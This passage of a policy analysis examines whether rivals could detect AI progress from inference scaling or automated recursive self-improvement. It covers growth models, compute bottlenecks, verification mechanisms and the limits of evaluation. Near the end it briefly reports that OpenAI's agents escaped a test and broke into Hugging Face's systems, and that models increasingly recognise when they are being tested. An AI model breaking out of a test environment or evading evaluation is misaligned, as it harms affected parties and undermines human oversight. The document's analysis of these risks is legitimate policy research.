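People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published the month before, notes that AI companies disclose little about how they get their best mathematical results, including how much inference they use. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a better model or more computation made the difference.

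### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running models on tests by multiplying token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because the best models may use more computation faster than its price falls. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much.

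By one estimate, about half of the progress on GPQA was associated with higher spending. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the yearly gain in log-odds was 1.30 before adjusting for price and 0.68 after. Spending mattered much less for software repair and competition mathematics, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of an answer. Among the seven models that had set a new GPQA record, adjusting for price made no difference, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

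The fall in prices overstates what a developer gains on hardware it already owns, because part of it comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better software alone contributed about a factor of three a year. At that rate, a result that takes 100 times the usual computation today would take the usual amount on the same chips in a little over four years. A customer, who benefits from the whole fall in prices, would wait only two to three years.

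Prices also differ between companies at any one time. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares models, scored GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index, at about a third of the cost per task. One model may be more efficient, or one company may take a larger margin, so a rival can't calculate the exact amount of computation a model uses from its price.

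### Many tasks or a few hard ones

Suppose a company's chips can work on a million tasks at once with ordinary effort. If every task took 100 times the computation, the same chips could handle only 10,000. The company doesn't have to treat all tasks alike, though. If it can handle N ordinary tasks, and gives a share f of its chips to tasks that each need k times the usual computation, the number of demanding tasks is

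n = f × N / k

The company could use a tenth of its chips to work on 1,000 tasks with 100 times the usual computation each, and still handle 900,000 ordinary tasks with the rest. At 10,000 times the usual computation, the same tenth would support only ten tasks.

Someone who knows how many chips a rival has can put a good upper limit on the total work it can do, but not on how well it can do a single task. Suppose two countries have the same model and one has ten times as many chips. That country can do ten times as much work in total. It can also use ten times as much computation on a single hard task, but at the rate in the o3 test that only multiplies its odds of success by 1.4. If it succeeded 87.5% of the time, the country with fewer chips would still succeed about 83% of the time.

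A few important tasks can require only a small number of chips. The $220,000 spent on the Erdős conjectures would rent 110,000 chip-hours at $2 each, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its training costs. A facility with 1,000 comparable chips, small enough to hide, could provide that in under five days. OpenAI's prices probably include a margin, in which case the work took fewer chip-hours. But the facility would need a copy of Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips, so a hidden site could use a frontier model on a few problems much more easily than it could train one.

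### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that inference-time scaling weakens rules based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that has since been rescinded. These thresholds rely on training compute being a reasonable measure of what a model can do. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each task. The draft agreement of November 2025 sets its ceiling at 10²⁴, so a developer could legally train such a model under it.

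The example depends on how much pre-training a given increase in inference is equivalent to, and nobody knows this well. Ord cites research that equates a tenfold increase in inference with a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training. Over four tenfold steps, 10,000 times the inference would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the pre-training. At the lower end, the model in his example would perform like one trained with about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European limit but below the Californian one. The model would also have to keep improving over all four steps.

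Ord also expects inference to make data centres less informative. A large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, whereas chips in many places can answer separate questions. Governments that watch only the largest sites would then find it harder to track frontier AI, and he thinks export controls would also become less effective. He wants regulators to keep thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He also wants them to test models with a large inference budget.

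The fixed supply of chips is the main reason to think the problem is limited. A model that needs 10,000 times the usual computation to reach a dangerous level can reach it on only one ten-thousandth as many tasks. Ord expects this to soften the immediate effect of the first human-level systems, which might cost more than human workers. The limit offers more protection against large-scale uses than small ones. A country that wanted to replace much of its workforce, or to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, would need far more chips if each copy had to think a hundred times longer, but a group that wanted help with one weapon would barely be affected. Ord makes a similar distinction about stolen models. A thief who wants to run a business on one still has to pay for the inference, while a thief with a few dangerous questions can afford to have the model think for a very long time.

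Inference can also be used in training. AlphaGo Zero learned by searching ahead to find better moves, training its network to choose those moves without searching, and then searching again with the improved network. After 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, through repeated rounds of computation-heavy reasoning followed by distillation. He stresses that this may not work, and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory was publicly known to have succeeded with it. If it did work, a company could make its best internal model much better without anyone outside knowing. The European threshold would count the computation, but the duties attached to it begin only when a company puts the model on the market.

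### When chips move from customers to internal work

If a company moved chips from serving customers to its own work, such as reinforcement learning, the site's power use and heat would probably change little. Customer traffic rises and falls over the day, so the site might run more evenly after the switch, but the difference would be small if the company already filled quiet hours with research.

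Customers are more likely to notice. They might get slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices, and the company might delay a product. These things also happen when demand grows faster than the company can add chips, so a rival that saw them would learn that computing power was short, but not why.

A small shift might cause none of these signs. Suppose a site the size of Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, uses half of them to serve customers. If the owner moved a tenth of that half to internal work, it would have the equivalent of 55,000 H100s, enough to repeat the whole Erdős effort 12 times a day. Customers would lose a tenth of their capacity. At the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, better software would make up for that in about five weeks if demand stayed level. If demand were growing quickly, as it has been for the leading companies,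 the owner would have to ration its customers or install more chips, and a rival can see new chips.

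## Automated AI research on installed hardware

A company that moves chips from serving customers to internal work can use them to run AI systems that look for better algorithms. If those systems find a way to halve the computation each of them needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and the larger number may find the next improvement sooner. Improvements could compound when AI systems do the research because the company gains more researchers as well as a better model, whereas a better training method found by human researchers only improves the model.

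Automated AI research is the intelligence recursion that MAIM's defenders want to treat as a red line, and a developer could in principle run it without buying any chips. At ordinary rates of progress, a six-month lead in methods gives only about a two- or threefold advantage. If automated research compounded, it could make the advantage hundreds of times larger within a year on the same number of chips, but researchers disagree about whether it would compound.

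### The feedback loop

Most attempts to answer this borrow a model of technological progress from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the speed of progress. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate when research effort stays constant.

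So far, developers have kept up the pace by hiring people and buying chips. If AI copies on fixed hardware do the research, R rises by itself, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

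In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work through both cases. They ignore duplication, so λ is 1, and assume that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

In the slow case r is 0.7, which makes β about 1.43. Each doubling of the software takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before, but there are only twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 35% longer. The second doubling takes 41 days, and the next three take 55, 74 and 100.

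In the fast case r is 3 and β is a third, so each doubling needs only 1.26 times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers finish it in 63% of the time. The first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The formula would fit an unlimited number of doublings into about 81 days in total. Physical limits would slow progress at some point, but nobody knows how far beyond the first automated researchers those limits lie.

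Even in the slow case, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, through five doublings. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that this is comparable to what AI now gains in a year from better software and more hardware combined. They point out that anyone planning to pause AI at this stage should allow for this growth, because stopping the supply of chips wouldn't stop progress immediately.

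### Which side of the line

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, Epoch AI measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, and put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

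None of these is a language model, and Eth and Davidson adjust the numbers by judgement. They raise r, perhaps by a factor of two, because gains from post-training add to gains from better training algorithms. They raise it again, perhaps by as much, because AI systems become more skilled as well as cheaper to run. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress all happened while researchers were getting more hardware every year. They put the chance that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%. The adjustments are about as large as r itself, so the result is better evidence that acceleration can't be ruled out than that it is likely.

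Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this into a simulation and add the computation that researchers use for experiments:

R ∝ L^α × C^(1 − α)

L is the work of AI researchers, C is the compute for experiments, and α is the weight of labour in research. If C is fixed, only L rises with the software, and the condition for acceleration becomes λα > β, which is harder to meet. With λ at 1 and β at 0.6, r would be 1.7 if only labour mattered. If labour and experiments had equal weight, r would be 0.83 and progress would slow down.

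Allowing for this, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limits. In about 60% of their simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. The distance to the limits is especially uncertain.

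In these models, a smarter AI is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can perform.

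Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, ever more copies pile onto the same tasks while people struggle with the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of copies has to spread over more tasks. Suppose AI can perform a share α of the tasks (a different α from the one above). However many copies there are, research effort can then be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff would achieve alone. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. By this formula, AI that can do half of the tasks can multiply research effort by no more than about six. If it can do 90% of them, the ceiling is about 370.

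Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. Capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, with a return of 3.45 where the threshold is 1. The return for efficiency is barely above the threshold at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

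Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Tadepalli all estimate roughly even odds. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use versions of the same equation and some of the same measurements. When a central estimate is close to the threshold and the uncertainty is wide, about half of a simulation's results will fall on each side. Tadepalli's figure also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and the need for that compute is the most serious objection to the idea.

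### Whether experiments would hold the process back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI systems produced ideas a thousand times faster on a fixed number of chips, most of the ideas might have to wait to be tested. How much this would slow research depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. Their formula for research effort includes an *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between compute K and labour L:

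R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight of compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and start at one unit each. If σ is 2, raising labour to 100 units multiplies research effort by about 30, and more labour keeps adding to it. If σ is 0.5, an unlimited amount of labour only doubles research effort. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, so after a brief speed-up progress would slow down again. Davidson and Houlden's simulation corresponds to a σ of exactly 1, between the two.

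Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over this period while computation became much cheaper. If a company responds by using far more compute per employee, compute is a good substitute for people. This approach gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

A second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Computation became cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell, so each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies paid for them anyway, which suggests that they had no substitute. Under this assumption, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation (σ) was −0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers would add nothing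 unless they also had more experiments.

Under the second version, a company that recursively improves its algorithms on fixed hardware can run the same number of near-frontier experiments however good the algorithms become. A better algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the company's best model more advanced, so a relevant experiment has to be more advanced too.

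Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their staff counts included people who don't do research, and they filled in many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is correct.

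Eth and Davidson think automated researchers would find ways around a shortage of experiments. They could run some experiments on much smaller models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and analyse each result more thoroughly than people have time to. And they could focus on prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which need little computation.

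The strength of this reply depends on how well small tests predict large ones, and for the transformer they did so badly. A fixed number of chips may also limit how much good a better algorithm can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is now the model's capability and T the compute used to train it. If T stays at 100 while A, the quality of the algorithms, rises from 10 to 100, C rises tenfold. After that, better algorithms don't help until the company has more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide here. Researchers may have invented methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever more compute, and they might look for other methods if the supply stopped growing.

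Laboratories could estimate how much their research progress depends on staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each or, more simply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No laboratory has published such a test.

Training time could also slow the process, because each new generation of automated researchers may need a training run lasting months. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took 90% as long, they would fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, although gains used to shorten runs can't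 also be used to improve the models.

### Measurements from the companies

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to ask whether the feedback was already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(growth of algorithms ÷ growth of research effort) × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index when its effective compute rises 2.7-fold. Algorithms and research effort are both estimated to have grown about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1. On these figures, a new model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

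Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point. In February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic's best model in the comparison scored 16 points higher than its 2025 counterpart. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

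An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be 9%, but the recent rate would be 17%, already above the threshold.

The conclusion also depends on the inputs. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for all training, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% a point. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which raises the threshold again. At the tenfold rate, the loop would be strong enough only if the true productivity gain were more than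 about threefold. The negative answer is therefore more likely right than wrong, but not by a wide margin.

Anthropic has published an index that rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. The index measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes, and a company would naturally hand over the easiest work first.

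By Tadepalli's formula, if AI could perform 26% of research tasks, an unlimited number of copies could multiply research effort by at most 2.2. This is a loose comparison because Anthropic's figure measures what Claude does, not everything it could do. But it fits Anthropic's finding that its progress has not doubled in speed for a sustained period.

The most striking speedups come from narrow tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude can make a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast. If that code accounted for half the running time of a larger process, the whole process would run only about twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model development much more than others, so progress may come in spurts that end when the parts AI hasn't sped up become the bottleneck. They think AI will help most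 with tasks where a program can easily check the result, such as making code faster, and less with designing new architectures.

Other measures have also risen quickly. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its model's research decisions with those of its researchers, the model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less and can't keep growing at that rate for long.

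The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that any of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Real tasks are a better test than lines of code because they include the judgement needed throughout a research project. If AI were already speeding up AI research as a whole, those results should improve, but a few flat months don't rule out later improvement. So far, the disagreement is mostly about which of several imperfect measures to trust.

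### What a rival would see

Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents running at once on its busiest research platform. By a rough calculation, they might need only about 280 H100-class chips. This assumes that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that the model has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, and that the chips run at the rate used earlier. Running a model takes about a third of the FLOP per token that training does, so a model of this size needs about 7×10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

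The true number of chips is surely higher, because leading models are probably larger, agents read a lot of text, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. But even a hundred times as many chips would be only about 2.5% of those at Colossus 2 and would draw around 23 MW at a site of almost a gigawatt, so the owner wouldn't need a new building.

Counting the agents wouldn't settle the question either. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. For a company with a thousand researchers, that is also 30,000 systems. That many agents could be helping people with routine programming or carrying out recursive self-improvement, depending on how well they work and how much they decide for themselves. Scher adds that AI researchers are considerably harder to detect than human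 ones, since a developer can copy them at will and smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

A hidden site would still be a poor place to start recursive improvement. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, a project with a hundredth of a leading company's chips has a hundredth of its research effort, because it can run fewer AI researchers and experiments. If λ is 0.5, the project progresses a tenth as fast from the same starting point, so a first doubling that takes the leader one month takes the project ten. It would be slower still if experiments are a stronger bottleneck than the formula assumes. The first decisive recursive improvement is therefore likely to happen in a data centre that rivals already know about.

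Some of the feedback would become visible later, because better AI brings in revenue, which companies spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fuller model but expect it to be slower than the software loop. Construction might therefore reveal an AI boom after the software had already improved a great deal.

### How long the response window would be

How much time rivals have to respond depends heavily on r. The table applies Eth and Davidson's formula to four values of r. The first doubling takes a month, as in their example, which is close to what Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up implies. A thousandfold improvement is about what AI now gains in three years from software and hardware together. The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that a rival takes three months to confirm that a recursion has begun.

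| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold improvement | Time left after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.4 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | under 3 months | none |

The formula leaves out anything that might slow the process, such as training new models, pauses for safety checks, or limits to the software. Davidson has separately estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and superhuman AI one to three times as long. At the top of that range, a recursion with an r of 1.2 would last about a year and a half, and a rival would have well over a year left.

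From their simulations, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance that a company would make at least three years' progress within four months, assuming it has fully automated its research and never stops to check the results. They put the chance of ten years' progress in that time at about 10%. If a developer did gain three years in four months, a rival that needed three months to confirm the recursive self-improvement would have a month or less left to act.

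Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from recursion to superintelligence to take months to years, which is broadly in line with these estimates. For a recursion to finish in days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, r would have to be very high, with few delays from experiments or training. But a window of several months helps only a rival that already has a source inside the company and a plan for sabotage, because one that starts to investigate when it hears rumours could easily use up the whole period.

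There may also be no clear moment from which to count, because progress can accelerate before research is fully autonomous. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, yet progress can accelerate without limit if the share that people must do shrinks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues' condition doesn't require full automation either. A company's progress could become self-sustaining while its researchers were still supervising the agents, and neither they nor a foreign spy among them might notice until they looked back at the figures.

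## What a rival could observe besides chips and buildings

If a company's own researchers can miss the moment when progress becomes self-sustaining, a foreign government that watches only the company's buildings has little chance of noticing it. People, code, finished models and company statements reveal more about software progress. A government can collect some of this evidence openly but would have to steal the rest, and some of it comes too late to act on.

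### People, code and products

Researchers can leave traces months before a project produces a result. Intelligence agencies can follow their messages and contacts, and Scher adds financial records, which might show a company renting AI chips or hiring. These traces are most useful for spotting a search for better algorithms, which depends on a few skilled people, and perhaps a new effort in reinforcement learning. They reveal little about distillation or extra computation per answer, because an existing team can do both. They show that people are working on something, but seldom what they have found.

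An insider can reveal any of the four routes. Insiders are also the most likely to warn within days that a company has turned its chips over to autonomous research. A source on the right team would know at once, but one in the sales department might learn nothing until the launch.

Code gives the most exact picture of a company's methods. A training program shows a model's architecture and reinforcement learning method before the run has finished, and the harness around a finished model shows how much computation it can use on a task. Distillation is better recorded in the logs of the teacher model's provider. A foreign agency would normally have to break in to get the code, and would then have to judge whether a new method works well, which the company itself may not know until it has tried the method at scale.

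Anyone can test a released model, but its score reflects all four routes combined, and outsiders can't separate them unless the developer also publishes its methods. The developer also decides when to release. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China runs models it hasn't made public, so outsiders have a limited view of what they can do. The average seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones therefore covers only the models that companies chose to release.

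When a company moves chips to internal work, customers may see slower answers and tighter limits within days or weeks. These changes could point to reinforcement learning, or to a model using far more computation on the company's own problems, but they are easy to misread. In January 2025 DeepSeek restricted new registrations to people with Chinese mobile numbers. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* attributes this to a rush of downloads, but an analyst who knew only about the restriction might have suspected a secret training run.

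Companies also disclose a good deal, usually weeks or months late. Anthropic has published the share of its research that Claude leads, one of the few public numbers on automated research. In November 2026 OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it should reflect pre-training improvements that outsiders otherwise find hard to see.

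Rivals can also read too much into what companies publish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo. The researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A commercial success could therefore alarm a rival government even if the company had little to do with its own government.

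### The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

Most of the signs that DeepSeek was a serious competitor were public before R1 came out. According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, the company had been publishing well-regarded models since November 2023. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, lists other signs. Chinese media profiled the company in 2023, reporting its aim of building AGI and its new 1,950-square-metre office. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote about its capabilities several times. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, ran China's largest scheme for reimbursing AI developers for compute, worth up to 250 million yuan a year. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3 and reported how many chip-hours the training took.

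R1 followed on 20 January. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that a week later the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell 18%, cutting its market value by $589 billion. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers. It is hard to say what the intelligence agencies knew, because much of their work is secret. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and infers that the agencies had not followed up with a warning about what DeepSeek had achieved.

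The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The estimate held up fairly well, since R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. Anyone who took the estimate seriously could have expected a competitor to release a model like R1 in early 2025. The bigger surprises were which company made it and how little it seemed to have cost.

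The most common misreading was to take DeepSeek's figures for a few training runs as the cost of the whole project. Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* notes that some sceptics suspected even those figures were too low and that the company had used more compute and money than it admitted. Investors feared that cheap models would end the boom in AI spending. A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026) called the episode "more of a hiccup".

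Sebastian Elbaum, a fellow at the Council, thought DeepSeek's limited resources had probably driven some of its gains. If he is right, a shortage of chips encouraged progress that a rival could not detect by counting chips.

Washington also had not analyzed DeepSeek's claims itself. Tim Fist testified to Congress that the first American reaction relied entirely on the company's account of what its model could do. He called for a government team that could predict the capabilities of unreleased foreign models from research papers, code, weights and indirect signs. Such a team would probably have helped here, because the information was easier to get than to understand.

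A Hoover Institution (2026) paper counts a new capability as a strategic surprise when decision-makers don't expect it and it alters the balance of power. R1 was unexpected but hardly altered the balance of power, because it was catch-up progress. The episode is mixed evidence about MAIM. Governments overlooked a company that was publishing its work, which suggests that they would do worse with one that hid it. But a project meant to win world dominance would get far more attention from spies than a hedge fund's AI laboratory did in 2024.

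### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on AI research, such as those in the draft agreement of November 2025, and grouped them by what they target. The table adds a judgement about whether a state could use them without its rival's consent.

| Target | Number | Examples | Without the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants | Whistleblowers, spying and sting operations |
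| Organisations that declare their work | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, signed statements by staff | Mostly no, though anyone can test a released model |
| Chips at known sites | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models write | No |
| Spread of AI that can do research | 3 | Protecting model weights and algorithms | Each state can protect its own |

Four mechanisms clearly work without consent: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known targets, intelligence gathering to find unknown ones, and stings that catch people willing to join a secret project. A foreign government could reward whistleblowers itself. Scher models the rewards on an American programme that gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family.

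Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements straightforward to introduce, but says that checking what chips are doing would first take a lot of research and development. The tools a state could use on its own today therefore rely mostly on people, and many of those that would examine the software directly need both consent and further development.

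Spying can still benefit from the consent of the country being watched. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other by its own means and forbade interference. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and allows short-notice inspections in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use strong inspection powers even after agreeing to them.

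Among the mechanisms that need consent, reviewing training code at known data centres looks especially useful. A hidden team that found a better algorithm would gain most by using it at scale. If the team took the algorithm to a large monitored cluster, inspectors could notice something new in the code before the stronger model existed. Code review couldn't catch a project that did all its training on hidden chips.

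Scher thinks only some tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, though counting every software engineer would give tens of millions. The draft agreement gives a similar estimate. He guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

The small number of experts helps a rival only temporarily. Most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but Scher says it will need only compute once AI systems can do the research. A secret project would then have fewer people who might talk. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of talking within a year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of a leak, and one of 20 people an 18% chance. Insiders don't act independently, and a government may not believe the one who talks. Still, a rival would have fewer human sources just as the recursion that MAIM's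 defenders want to catch became possible.

### When access is not enough

Even an inspector with access to a rival's model may not be able to tell how capable it is. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

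Two models with horizons of 16 and 64 hours might therefore look much the same. By Tadepalli's figures, the horizon doubles every four to seven months, so the second model would be 8 to 14 months ahead of the first. That is longer than the average gap between released American and Chinese models. By this measure, at least, inspectors with full access to both countries' best systems might be unable to tell which country was ahead.

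More and longer tasks would help, but people would have to keep writing them, which costs money. Even then, Scher points out, researchers can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and newer models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He concludes that an unexpectedly high score can justify an investigation but can't prove a breach. A low score proves even less, because researchers can't yet put an upper limit on what a model can do.

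Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also says that some of the most serious risks come from models a company uses internally long before anyone outside sees them.

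OpenAI itself needed time to understand that attack, although it owned the models and ran the test in which they had escaped. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, it found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. A foreign intelligence agency with a source in the company would have had to wait at least until someone there knew.

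Nine days is short compared with the three months a rival has to confirm a recursion in the earlier examples, so a delay like this would not ruin MAIM by itself. But it weakens the assumption that a spy inside the right company would learn about a dangerous development as it happened.

### Evaluators inside American companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's arrangement started first. On 15 October the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's.

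METR's team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

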